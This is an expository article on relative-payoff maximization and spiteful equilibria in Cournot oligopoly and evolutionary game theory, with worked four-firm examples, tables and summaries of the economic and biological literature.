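# Relative-Payoff Maximization and Spiteful Equilibria in Oligopoly and Evolutionary Game Theory

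## The quantity-setting market and the meaning of relative payoff

A player that maximizes relative payoff seeks a lead over others rather than a high payoff for its own sake. Economists study this behaviour in oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers. Biologists study it in small populations, where an animal can out-reproduce its neighbours by doing well or by making them do badly. In both settings, a player may lower its own payoff because doing so lowers its rivals' payoffs more. In a spiteful equilibrium, every player keeps doing this because any player that stopped alone would fall behind the rest.

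The usual market for studying the subject goes back to the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described firms that sell the same good and choose only how much of it to produce. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, built a version with four firms for a laboratory experiment in Berlin. Each firm picks a quantity between 0 and 100, and a computer buys everything on offer. The price is 100 minus total output, or zero if total output exceeds 100. Every unit costs 1 to make and there are no fixed costs, so as long as the price is above zero

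profit = (price − 1) × own output = (99 − total output) × own output.

This profit is the firm's absolute payoff: what it earns, whatever the others earn. (Huck and colleagues, who published the experiment in 1999, found that markets became more competitive when sellers could see one another's quantities and profits.)

### Three benchmarks

Suppose first that the four firms maximize their joint profit, (99 − Q) × Q, where Q is total output. This profit is largest at Q = 49.5. Splitting this output equally gives 12.375 units per firm, the collusive output.

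If each firm maximizes its own profit and takes the other three firms' quantities as fixed, the only equilibrium is for each to produce the Cournot output of 99/5 = 19.8 units.

In the third benchmark, named after the economist Léon Walras, each firm assumes it cannot influence the price and produces whatever would be most profitable at that price. Each additional unit costs 1 to produce, so a firm would want to expand without limit at any higher price and would produce nothing at any lower one. The market can therefore settle only at a price of 1. Total output is then 99, and an equal split gives the Walrasian output of 24.75 per firm.

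| Benchmark | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 12.375 | 50.5 | 612.56 | 1,225 | 3,675 |
| Cournot | 19.8 | 20.8 | 392.04 | 3,136 | 4,704 |
| Walrasian | 24.75 | 1 | 0 | 4,901 | 4,901 |

The outputs follow from general formulas in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose, 2025). With n firms, price a − bQ and unit cost c, each firm produces (a − c)/2nb under collusion, (a − c)/(n + 1)b in the Cournot case and (a − c)/nb in the Walrasian case. Total Cournot output is 66 with two firms, 79.2 with four and 90 with ten, and it approaches 99 as more firms enter. The gap between ordinary profit-seeking and the competitive outcome is therefore widest when there are few firms.

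Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. With this demand curve it equals Q²/2. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the four firms' profits. The last two columns show why profit is a poor measure of how well the market works, since firms earn most under collusion, when total surplus is lowest. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2012) compares social welfare at the Cournot equilibrium, and under collusion, with the maximum possible. By this measure, collusion in the four-firm market achieves 75 per cent of the maximum, Cournot competition 96 per cent and the Walrasian outcome 100 per cent.

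Much of game theory leaves out the buyers. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines the "social optimum" of such a market as the total output that maximizes the firms' summed payoffs, which here is the collusive 49.5. This criterion ranks the rows of the table in the opposite order from one that counts the buyers' gains. Markets are also unusual in that someone benefits when the players compete their profits away. *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) describes a rent-seeking contest in which players spend money to raise their chances of winning a prize. Nobody recovers what the losers spent, and there are no buyers to benefit from fiercer competition.

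### Why a profit-maximizing firm stops at Cournot output

A firm that produces more gains the margin (price minus cost) on the extra output but lowers the price of everything it already sells. Each additional unit of total output lowers the price by 1, so for each unit it adds, the firm loses an amount equal to its current output. It gains from expanding as long as the margin exceeds its own output, and the two are equal when each firm produces 19.8 units.

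A change of one whole unit shows the same thing. If one firm raises its output from 19.8 to 20.8 while the others keep theirs fixed, the price falls to 19.8, the margin to 18.8, and the firm's profit to 18.8 × 20.8 = 391.04, which is 1.00 less than before. Cutting output by one unit also lowers profit by exactly 1.00. Huck and colleagues' algebra gives the general rule that a firm that strays from its most profitable quantity by some amount loses the square of that amount, so small mistakes reduce its profit very little.

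The four outputs of 19.8 form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice. At either of the other benchmarks, a firm that cares only about its own profit has a reason to change its output. If three firms keep to the collusive 12.375, the fourth does best by producing about 30.94, which raises its profit from 612.56 to 957.13 and cuts each rival's to 382.85. If three firms keep to the Walrasian 24.75, the fourth does best by halving its output to 12.375, which raises its profit from zero to 153.14.

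The firm's most profitable quantity, its best reply, depends on what the others do. In this market it is

best reply = (99 − rivals' total output) / 2.

When the other three firms together add 10 units, a firm's best reply falls by 5. Quantities in this market are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that more by one player makes the others want to do less. Actions that make the others want to do more are strategic complements. Alós-Ferrer and Ania give an example of complements from a model by the economist Peter Diamond, in which people produce goods and must then find someone to trade with. A person's success at finding a partner rises with the total effort in the economy as well as with their own, so each person gains more from extra effort when others exert more.

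### Relative payoff and the weight λ

A player's relative payoff is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the other players. In *On the relation between Sion's minimax theorem and existence of Nash equilibrium*, Satoh and Tanaka (2018) write it for four firms as a firm's own profit minus one third of the sum of the other three profits. The firm that raised its output from 19.8 to 20.8 units now earns 391.04, less than before, but each rival's profit has fallen further, to 18.8 × 19.8 = 372.24. The firm's relative payoff has therefore risen from zero to 18.80.

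Satoh and Tanaka point out that the four relative profits always add up to zero, because each firm's profit adds to its own relative profit and subtracts the same total from the others'. The game in relative profits is therefore zero-sum, even though the market is not. Every firm has a relative payoff of zero in every row of the table. A firm that cared only about relative payoff would be indifferent between earning 612.56 among rivals that earn the same and earning nothing among rivals that earn nothing. The four firms can therefore compete away 2,450 in joint profit without changing any firm's relative payoff.

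Few players need be so extreme. The relative weight λ measures how much a player subtracts for its rivals:

objective = own profit − λ × average profit of the rivals.

A firm maximizes only its own profit when λ = 0 and only its relative payoff when λ = 1. When λ is negative, the firm also values its rivals' profits. At λ = −3, it gives each of its three rivals' profits the same weight as its own, so it maximizes the joint profit of all four firms.

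Even a small positive weight λ gives a firm reason to produce more than its Cournot output. One extra unit lowers the firm's own profit by 1.00 and its rivals' average profit by 19.80, so it changes the objective by 19.8λ − 1, which is positive once λ exceeds about 0.05. The threshold is lower for smaller steps, because the firm's own loss shrinks with the square of the step and the rivals' loss only in proportion to it. Firms therefore stay at Cournot output only when λ is exactly zero.

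Comparing weights across papers requires care, because an objective that subtracts the sum of rivals' profits puts three times as much weight on them in a four-firm market as one that subtracts their average. Relative payoff can also be measured by a firm's rank, its share of total profit or its lead over the best rival, and these measures need not give the same incentives.

### Spiteful acts and spiteful motives

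An act is spiteful if it lowers the actor's own payoff and lowers others' payoffs more. For example, producing one unit more than the Cournot output lowers the firm's payoff by 1.00 and each rival's by 19.80.

Adding a unit of output can also be selfish rather than spiteful. Suppose all four firms produce the collusive quantity of 12.375, and one of them adds a unit. Its profit rises by 36.13, while each rival loses 12.38. The firm's relative payoff goes up, as before, but here the higher profit is itself a reason to add the unit. Whether a harmful act is spiteful therefore depends on how it affects the actor as well as others. Biologists make the same distinction. *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, classifies social acts by their effect on the lifetime reproductive success of actor and recipient. It defines an act as selfish if the actor gains and the recipient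 loses, and as spiteful if both lose.

Whether an act is spiteful depends on what one counts as the payoff. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) count offspring that survive to adulthood. They consider an animal that holds a larger territory than it needs, which reduces the number of young it can produce. Earlier writers had called this spite, but Patel and colleagues classify it as selfishness because the animal's offspring face fewer competitors and the animal gains on balance. Producing an extra unit at Cournot output could also be called selfish if a firm's survival depended on its lead over its rivals, since the firm would lose profit but improve its chances of survival. Economists who follow Mark Schaffer, who brought the idea of spite into the theory of the firm in 1989, count profit as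 the payoff, so they classify the act as spiteful. Much of the apparent disagreement between biologists and economists about whether spite can evolve results from these different definitions of payoff.

A spiteful preference, unlike spiteful behaviour, is a motive that values others' losses for their own sake. A player who can either leave both sides with 10 or keep 10 and reduce the other to 4 will be indifferent if they care only about their own payoff, but will choose the second option if they have a spiteful preference. That choice is not spiteful behaviour, because it does not lower the player's own payoff. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated choices of this kind, with victims who could not tell that anyone had harmed them. Most participants either avoided harm altogether or did as much of it as the rules allowed.

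People who worry about conflict between AI systems define spite by motive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines it as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake. Such an agent is less averse to conflict that destroys resources on both sides, because it values the other side's loss.

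A person's motive for harming someone else at a loss to themselves cannot be inferred from the act alone. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 346 participants in which a player could give up one point to remove three from a partner. Giving up 2 points to remove 6 leaves the player 4 points better off relative to the partner. Someone might do this to get ahead, to enjoy the partner's loss, or to punish the partner. Watson and colleagues separate punishment from spite because the punisher uses harm to change the target's future behaviour. They illustrate the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after a theft, which looks like punishment, while capuchin monkeys did it to any partner that had more food, however the partner had got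 it. Participants in the online game could also give up points to benefit their partner, an option missing from many earlier experiments, and on the whole they leaned towards altruism. This is some reason to doubt that spiteful preferences are as common as those earlier experiments suggest.

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that people who punish often want to equalize or raise their own payoff relative to the target's, so what looks like spite is competition for position. The weight λ describes such choices but not the motives behind them. A firm's manager may hold a positive λ because the contract pays a bonus for beating the industry average, and would be glad to see rivals prosper under a different contract. A player that holds a positive λ as a final aim has a spiteful preference. A firm that copies what its most successful rival did last year may have no view about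 its rivals' profits, but can end up behaving as if it wanted to harm them.

Relative comparisons can enter a market by several routes. They may be part of the firms' objectives, or owners may write them into managers' contracts. They can also enter through selection in a small population, or through imitation. Under selection, a common strategy passes Schaffer's test of stability if a lone deviant would earn no more than those who keep to it. For imitation, Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms that copy the most profitable among them, with rare mistakes, produce the Walrasian output almost all the time. The question is how each route affects output, profit and the buyers' share, and when it stops working or has the opposite effect.

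## What changes when firms maximize profit relative to rivals

Suppose that each of the four firms maximizes its own profit minus λ times the average profit of its rivals, and that all four have the same λ. How they came to have this objective makes no difference to the calculation. An ordinary firm stops expanding when the margin has fallen to its own output. A firm with a relative objective also counts as a gain, with weight λ, what the lower price costs its rivals on average, which is their average output for each unit it adds. It therefore stops expanding where

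margin = own output − λ × rivals' average output.

When all firms produce the same amount, this becomes

price − cost = (1 − λ) × output × slope of demand,

where the slope is the fall in price for each extra unit, which is 1 here. The margin is also 99 − 4 × output, so each firm produces 99/(5 − λ).

| λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Ordinary firms giving the same price |
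|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (collusive) | 12.375 | 50.5 | 612.56 | 1,225 | 1 |
| 0 (Cournot) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 392.04 | 3,136 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 12 | 242 | 3,872 | 8 |
| 1 (Walrasian) | 24.75 | 1 | 0 | 4,901 | no finite number |

The last column shows the number of firms maximizing only their own profit that would result in the same price, which is 4/(1 − λ). A weight of 0.5 therefore has the same effect on price as doubling the number of sellers, and a weight of 0.9 the same effect as multiplying it by ten. Profit is much more sensitive to λ than output is. As λ rises from 0 to 0.5, output rises by 11 per cent and profit falls by 38 per cent. The four firms together lose 600, and the buyers gain 736.

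### Why two firms are enough for a competitive price

Under ordinary profit maximization, the price approaches cost only as the number of firms grows, but with λ = 1 it equals cost whenever there are two or more firms. When all firms sell the same amount, a fall in the price reduces their profits equally and leaves their relative payoffs unchanged. Firms therefore have no reason to hold back output to keep the price up. Like a price-taking firm, each considers only whether an extra unit sells for more than it costs to make.

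For two firms with the same unit cost, the whole argument fits into one expression:

lead over the rival = margin × (own output − rival's output).

Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, use it to show that producing half the competitive total is "unbeatable", meaning that a firm that does so never earns less than its rival. Here that output is 49.5, half of 99. If the rival produces 33, the Cournot output with two firms, the margin is 16.5 and the firm earns 816.75 against the rival's 544.50. If the rival produces 60, the price drops to zero and both firms lose 1 on every unit, so the rival loses more because it sells more. The proof requires only that the price is above cost when total output is below the competitive level and below cost when total output is above it, so the demand curve need not be a straight line.

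In the four-firm market, a firm that produces 24.75 has a relative payoff of 3 × (24.75 − rivals' average output)² as long as the price is above zero, so its profit cannot fall below its rivals' average either. But 24.75 is not always its best choice. If its three rivals each produce the Cournot output of 19.8, it gets a lead of 73.51 by producing 24.75 and 98.01 by producing 29.7. A relative maximizer with three rivals therefore still has to guess what they will do, whereas one with a single rival can produce 49.5 without knowing anything about that rival.

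### The zero-sum game and its equilibria

When λ = 1 the game is zero-sum, so if there are only two firms, no agreement can help both. When λ is below 1, both firms can gain from restraint. At λ = 0.5, for example, a rise of 100 in both firms' profits raises each firm's objective by 50.

A zero-sum game need not have an equilibrium in which both players make definite choices. In rock-paper-scissors, every action loses to another, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) proves that when a symmetric two-player game has finitely many actions, its relative game lacks an equilibrium in definite choices exactly when every action loses to some other action, which makes it a "generalized rock-paper-scissors" game. Otherwise, both players can choose an action that loses to no other.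 They then tie at zero, and neither can gain by switching.

A game with only two actions cannot have such a cycle, so it always has an equilibrium in relative payoffs, though that equilibrium may be very bad for both players. In an example from Duersch and colleagues, two players choose between A and B. If both choose A, each gets 4, and if both choose B, each gets 0. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B gets 2. A player who cares only about their own payoff should choose A whatever the other does. But switching to B against an opponent who plays A lowers the player's payoff by 2 and the opponent's by 3, which puts the player ahead. Two relative maximizers therefore both choose B and get 0.

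Duersch and colleagues also give conditions that are easier to check in economic models. An equilibrium exists if the actions can be ordered so that, against any action by the rival, the relative payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. A stronger condition is that each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on its own action, a part that depends only on the rival's, and a part that is the same for both players. The common part cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other, so each player has an action that is best whatever the rival does.

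In a Cournot market with two firms, for example, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns a profit of 99x − x² − xy. The rival's profit contains the same xy term, so the term cancels and the firm's lead over its rival is (99x − x²) − (99y − y²). The firm maximizes this lead at x = 49.5 for any y. Two-player games of contributing to a public good or using a common resource, such as a fishery, have the same structure.

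### When the two products differ

Most rivals do not sell identical goods. Suppose that two firms each face

price = a − own output − b × rival's output,

where b runs from 0, for unrelated goods, to 1, for identical ones. The term b × own output × rival's output reduces both firms' profits equally and so cancels from the difference. What remains for a firm with unit cost c is (a − c) × own output − own output², minus the same expression for the rival if its cost is also c. Each firm therefore produces (a − c)/2 whatever the rival does, and b does not affect its choice at all.

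In the table, a − c = 99, b = 0.5, and the markup is price minus cost. The table also includes Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices and buyers decide how much to purchase.

| Two firms, b = 0.5 | Output per firm | Markup | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 33 | 49.5 | 1,633.50 |
| Own profit, choosing quantities | 39.6 | 39.6 | 1,568.16 |
| Own profit, choosing prices | 44 | 33 | 1,452.00 |
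| Relative profit | 49.5 | 24.75 | 1,225.13 |
| Price equal to cost | 66 | 0 | 0 |

*Equivalance of Cournot and Bertrand equilibria in differentiated duopoly* (Tanaka, 2013) finds that, under either form of competition, firms that maximize relative profit produce more than firms that maximize their own profit, but well below the competitive output. If an extra unit lowers the firm's own price by 1 and the rival's by b = 0.5, the harm to the rival offsets only half of what the firm loses on its existing sales. The markup is (1 − b) × output, which is zero only when the goods are identical (b = 1). When the goods are unrelated (b = 0), neither firm can affect the other, and each behaves as a monopolist.

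Amir and colleagues compare the two objectives across all values of b. Ordinary Cournot firms produce a third less than relative maximizers when the goods are identical, a fifth less when b = 0.5, and the same amount when the goods are unrelated. Relative maximization therefore reduces profits and benefits buyers most when customers see little difference between the products.

If the goods are complements, like printers and ink, selling more of one raises the price of the other, so b is negative. The effect then reverses, and relative maximizers produce less than ordinary Cournot firms because producing more would help the other firm. At b = −0.5, ordinary Cournot firms would produce 66 each, while relative maximizers still produce 49.5 each.

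### Choosing prices or quantities

The markup ordinary firms charge depends on whether they choose prices or quantities. A firm that takes its rival's price as fixed expects a price cut to win customers from the rival. If it instead takes the rival's quantity as fixed, it expects the rival to sell as much as before, so it must cut its price further to sell an extra unit. The markup in the table is therefore 33 when firms set prices and 39.6 when they set quantities.

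Cournot and Bertrand competition lead to the same equilibrium when two firms each maximize profit relative to the other. *Relative profit maximization and equivalence of Cournot and Bertrand equilibria* (Satoh and Tanaka, 2014) proved this for linear demand, even when the firms differ in their costs and in the demand for their goods. *Equivalence of Cournot and Bertrand Equilibria in Duopoly under Relative Profit Maximization* (Satoh and Tanaka, 2016) extended the result to general demand and cost functions.

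The result follows from the zero-sum property. At an equilibrium in quantities, a marginal change in firm A's output does not alter A's relative profit, because A has already maximized it. A marginal change in firm B's output does not alter B's relative profit for the same reason, and so does not alter A's, which is the negative of B's. Changing a price amounts to changing some combination of the two quantities, so a marginal price change does not alter relative profit either. The equilibrium in quantities is therefore also an equilibrium in prices.

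With three or more firms, no single rival's relative profit is the exact opposite of the firm's own, so this argument no longer holds. Satoh and Tanaka (2014), in *Relative profit maximization in asymmetric oligopoly*, show that competing in prices and competing in quantities still lead to the same outcome if all firms have equal costs. If costs differ, firms with below-average costs produce more and charge less under price competition than under quantity competition, and firms with above-average costs do the opposite. The difference can be small. Suppose a = 100, b = 0.5, and one of four firms has a unit cost of 1 while the others have a unit cost of 5. By their formulas, the low-cost firm produces 33.8 units when firms choose quantities and 34.5 when they choose prices.

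### Unequal costs

Unequal costs matter more when the goods are identical. Setting b = 1 in Satoh and Tanaka's quantity formulas gives a price equal to the firms' average unit cost. If one firm's unit cost in the four-firm market rises from 1 to 5 while the others' stay at 1, the average cost and the price are both 2. Each low-cost firm produces 25.25 units and earns 25.25. The high-cost firm produces 22.25 units and loses 3 on each, or 66.75 in total.

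A firm maximizing its own profit would shut down, but the relative maximizer keeps producing because its output holds down its rivals' profits. If it stopped and its rivals kept their outputs unchanged, the price would rise to 24.25, each rival would earn 587, and the firm's relative payoff would fall from −92 to −587.

The usual link between relative objectives and efficiency therefore depends on the firms being alike. If the firms were price takers, the high-cost firm would leave and the price would be 1. Relative maximizers instead keep the price at 2 and make 22.25 of the 98 units at five times the necessary cost. The high-cost firm produces 23 per cent of output, slightly more than the 21 per cent it would produce under ordinary Cournot competition.

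### λ as a measure of competition, and its effect on research

Since λ moves the price smoothly from the monopoly level to cost, economists can use it to represent how competitive a market is without claiming that firms want to harm one another. *Relative Performance and R&D Competition* (Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato, 2009) uses it this way to study an old disagreement about whether monopoly or competition leads to more research. In its model, two firms first choose how much to spend on research that lowers their unit costs, then see each other's spending and choose how much to produce.

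A higher λ has two opposite effects on research. Firms produce more, so they save more from a cut in unit cost. But research also has a strategic benefit, because a firm with lower costs produces more, which leads its rival to produce less. This benefit shrinks as λ rises, since firms respond less to one another's output, and in a duopoly with λ = 1 they do not respond at all. Matsumura and colleagues find that research spending falls as λ rises to one third and increases after that.

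Their formulas also show how large these effects are. When the highest price buyers would pay exceeds unit cost by 99, lowering its own unit cost by 1 is worth 44 to a firm at λ = 0, about 43.3 at λ = 1/3 and 49.5 at λ = 1. The incentive to do research therefore dips only slightly at first, and at λ = 1 it is about an eighth stronger than for Cournot firms.

Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato (2013), in *Competitiveness and R&D competition revisited*, present the U-shape as a way to get results like those of both sides from a single model. This works much better for two firms than for more. With n firms, the formula in the 2009 version puts the turning point at λ = (n − 1)²/(n + 1), which is 1 for three firms and 1.8 for four. In the four-firm market, research therefore falls throughout the range from collusion (λ = −3) to the competitive price (λ = 1). The value to a firm of lowering its own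 cost by 1 falls from 49.5 at λ = −3 to 31.7 at λ = 0 and 24.75 at λ = 1.

Research also declines steadily as λ rises if the firms choose it together to maximize their joint profits and share the results. When λ is high, most of the gain from a shared cost reduction goes to buyers, so the firms have little reason to pay for it. Matsumura and colleagues compare the research that two firms do separately with the amount a planner would choose if it could set research spending but not output. The firms do too much research when λ is negative and too little when it is between 0 and 1. So although buyers benefit from lower prices at a given level of cost, they may lose some of the cost reductions they would otherwise have had.

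### Other ways of measuring a lead

A firm may compare its profit with the average profit of its rivals, with that of the most profitable rival, or with that of one particular rival. Matsumura and colleagues note that all three comparisons give the same results in their model. This is because an extra unit of output lowers the price for everyone, which reduces each rival's profit by the same amount when all firms produce the same quantity.

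Including firms from other markets in the comparison does change a firm's output. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland 2006), a firm compares its profit with the average of all other firms, including some in other markets whose profits it cannot affect. With two separate markets of four firms each, only three of a firm's seven rivals lose profit when it expands, so its effective weight is 3/7 and it produces 21.66 units. The more outside firms the comparison includes, the closer the firm's output is to the ordinary Cournot level.

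A firm could also maximize the ratio of its profit to its rival's. When two firms sell the same good at the same cost, they earn the same margin, so the ratio of their profits equals the ratio of their outputs. Each firm can improve its ratio by producing more as long as the price stays above cost. This drives the price towards cost, where both profits are zero and the ratio is undefined. The problem does not arise in the differentiated market with b = 0.5. There, no firm can earn more than a rival that produces 49.5, so it cannot raise the ratio above 1, and the equilibrium is the same as when firms maximize the difference in their profits.

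Rewarding managers by rank leads to the same outcome for the same reason. Amir and colleagues imagine a company with two plants that gives a fixed bonus to the manager who earns the higher profit and splits it if they tie. Each manager chooses the unbeatable output. If the plants make identical goods, the company earns no profit, even though it introduced the bonus to encourage profit.

Rewarding managers for rank has much less of this effect when costs differ. Suppose the plants make identical goods at unit costs of 1 and 5. The low-cost manager wins with any output between about 36 and 63 and has no reason to prefer one to another, while the high-cost manager loses whatever they do. If the reward depended on the size of the lead, the low-cost manager would still choose 49.5.

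Competing for rank also changes how firms treat risk. Suppose that three firms are sure to earn 392 each and the most profitable of the four wins a prize. If the fourth also earns 392, it has a one-in-four chance of winning. If it takes a gamble that pays 500 or 200 with equal chances, it wins half the time, but its average profit falls to 350. A firm that cared only about the expected size of its lead would refuse the gamble. A penalty for coming last discourages the gamble, because gambling makes last place more likely.

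Maximizing market share differs from maximizing relative profit because market share does not depend directly on cost. Satoh and Tanaka introduce their model of relative profit with examples from Japan, such as the contest for market share among breweries and car makers, but the two goals lead to different behaviour. A firm that maximizes its lead in profit will not sell below cost if its rivals are producing the same amount, because at such a price the largest seller makes the largest loss, while a firm that maximizes market share has no such reason to limit its output.

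Many firms will care about both profit and market share. In the four-firm market, suppose that each firm values an extra percentage point of market share as much as 32.67 of profit. Equilibrium output is then exactly Walrasian, and if the firms value share more than this, they sell below cost. *Managerial bonus systems in a differentiated duopoly*, by Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn, compares bonuses for managers based on profit alone, profit and sales, profit and market share, and relative profit. It reports that relative profit strictly dominates the others when the products are perfect substitutes.

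## Why spite can be stable in a small population

Economists often defend the assumption of profit maximization by arguing that firms that happen to produce the most profitable output should outlast the rest, even though their managers may never work out what that output is. Armen Alchian gave an early evolutionary version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling, even though no traveller planned the route.

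Alchian argued that firms survive if they make positive profits, and that survival depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone runs slowly. He also warned against treating survival as evidence of skill. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that profit maximization "summarises appropriately" the conditions for a firm's survival.

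Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's claim is not generally true. A firm with market power, whose output affects the price, can give up some of its own profit to reduce its competitors' profits by more. This lowers its chance of survival but lowers theirs further, so it is more likely to survive than they are.

Suppose that each firm in the four-firm market also pays a fixed cost of 300. At the Cournot output of 19.8 units, each earns a profit of 92. If one firm raises its output to 24.75, it earns 67.5 while each of the others makes a loss of 6. By Alchian's criterion, the three firms that kept to the Cournot output disappear and the aggressive one survives. The three could have covered their fixed costs and survived by cutting output to 18.56 each. Evolutionary models usually leave out such adjustments. Each player keeps the strategy it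 has inherited or adopted, and the number of players using each strategy changes.

Without the fixed cost, all four firms would stay profitable. The aggressive firm would gain only if its survival or growth depended on how its profit compared with its rivals' profits, for example because investors moved money from less profitable firms to more profitable ones. Schaffer's objection therefore applies only if firms have market power and selection favors a firm when its rivals lose money.

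### The condition for stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot displace it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in 1973, implicitly assuming an infinite population. In such a population, a newcomer has no noticeable effect on the average player, so it gains no advantage by harming others. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

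Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations. Finite populations differ because a lone deviant never meets itself. In the four-firm market, the deviant faces three incumbents (firms that use the common strategy), while each incumbent faces two other incumbents and the deviant.

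Write π(x | y, z, w) for the profit of a firm that produces x while its rivals produce y, z and w. The common output s is stable if, for every other output m,

π(m | s, s, s) ≤ π(s | m, s, s).

The left side is the deviant's profit and the right side is an incumbent's profit after the deviation. A Nash equilibrium instead requires π(m | s, s, s) ≤ π(s | s, s, s), which compares the deviant's profit with what it earned before. A deviation that lowers everyone's profit never violates the Nash condition, but it violates the stability condition if the incumbents lose more than the deviant does.

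Moving everything to one side gives the deviant's lead:

lead = π(m | s, s, s) − π(s | m, s, s).

When m equals s, all four firms earn the same profit, so the lead is zero. If s is stable, no other output makes the lead positive, so producing s maximizes a firm's lead over rivals that also produce s. Those rivals all earn the same profit, so the firm's lead over one of them equals its lead over their average, which is its relative payoff. The same holds for every firm, so a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense exactly when it forms a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in relative payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Ania note that this equivalence holds for any symmetric game in which the whole population plays together.

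### Testing Cournot and Walrasian output

Suppose all four firms produce the Cournot output and earn 392.0 each, and one of them raises its output to 24.75. The margin falls from 19.8 to 14.85, so the deviant earns 367.5 and each rival earns 294.0. All four firms earn less than before, but the deviant now earns 73.5 more than each rival, so the Cournot output is not stable when firms maximize relative payoff.

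Now suppose all four produce the Walrasian output of 24.75 and earn nothing, and one cuts back to 19.8. The margin rises from zero to 4.95, so the deviant gains 98.0, but each rival gains 122.5 because it sells more at the same margin. A firm concerned only with its own profit would welcome the change, but selection on relative profit would count against it. In general, a firm that cuts its output by d units from the Walrasian level raises the margin by d and earns d² less than each rival. A firm that produces more than 24.75 also falls behind, because it sells the most at a price below cost. Walrasian output therefore passes Schaffer's test against both smaller and larger outputs.

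Schaffer's condition considers only one deviant at a time. Alós-Ferrer and Ania call a strategy globally stable if it also does at least as well as any single alternative when several players have switched to that alternative. Walrasian output in this market meets the stricter condition too:

| Firms producing 19.8 | Profit of each | Profit of each firm still producing 24.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
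| 1 | 98.0 | 122.5 |
| 2 | 196.0 | 245.0 |
| 3 | 294.0 | 367.5 |
| 4 | 392.0 | – |

Each firm that switches raises the profit of all four, including its own. But at every step the firms that have not switched earn more than those that have, so selection works against switching.

Schaffer's condition can also favour a strategy that bankrupts every firm that uses it. If each of the four firms has a fixed cost of 100, each loses 100 at the Walrasian output, but that output still meets the condition because the fixed cost reduces every firm's profit equally. Ireland doubts that other firms would copy a bankrupt firm, so he also requires that a successful deviant not make a loss. The stable output then drops to 23.69 and the price rises to 5.22, so every firm breaks even. A firm that produced more would make a loss, and one that produced less would earn less than its rivals. The threat of entry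 can also hold profits at zero, but here no potential entrants are needed.

### How population size sets the weight on rivals

All members of the population have so far competed in the same market, which biologists call playing the field. Schaffer also considered populations in which only some members meet at a time. Suppose that markets of n firms form at random from a population of N, and that one firm in the population is a deviant. The deviant always faces n − 1 incumbents. An incumbent has n − 1 rivals out of N − 1 other firms, so the chance that one of them is the deviant is (n − 1)/(N − 1). Call this chance λ. With n = 4, an incumbent's average profit is

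λ × π(s | m, s, s) + (1 − λ) × π(s | s, s, s).

The deviant does not affect the last term. The stable output is therefore the one at which no firm can raise its own profit minus λ times its rivals' profit by deviating. This λ is the relative weight from the earlier sections, but here the number of firms determines it, not anyone's aims. It is also the weight in Ireland's comparison across separate, fixed markets.

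In the four-firm market, the stable output is 99/(5 − λ):

| Firms in the population (N) | λ | Stable output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 24.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 21.2 | 15.1 | 300 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 352 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 385 |
| No limit | 0 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 392 |

This agrees with Schaffer's general findings that spite becomes stronger as the population shrinks and that the usual theory, with pairwise contests in an infinite population, is a special case. In that case, n = 2, N is infinite, and λ is zero.

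Because λ falls as the population grows, the same spiteful act can succeed in a small population and fail in a large one. A firm that raises its output from 19.8 to 24.75 loses 24.5 in profit and costs each rival in its market 98.0, four times as much. It earns more than the average incumbent only if λ is above one quarter, which requires a population of fewer than 13 firms. Smaller increases in output cost the firm much less relative to the harm they do, so they can succeed in larger populations. This is why the stable output with 100 firms is still slightly above the Cournot level.

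The formula also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Qin and Stuart found in 1997 that Cournot output is evolutionarily stable, and Possajennikov found in 2003 that Walrasian output is. Ireland points out that Qin and Stuart assumed a very large number of separate markets, while Possajennikov assumed that the whole population supplied a single market.

If the population instead grows because more firms join the same market, λ stays at 1. The stable output is then 25 per cent above Cournot output with four firms and 10 per cent above it with ten.

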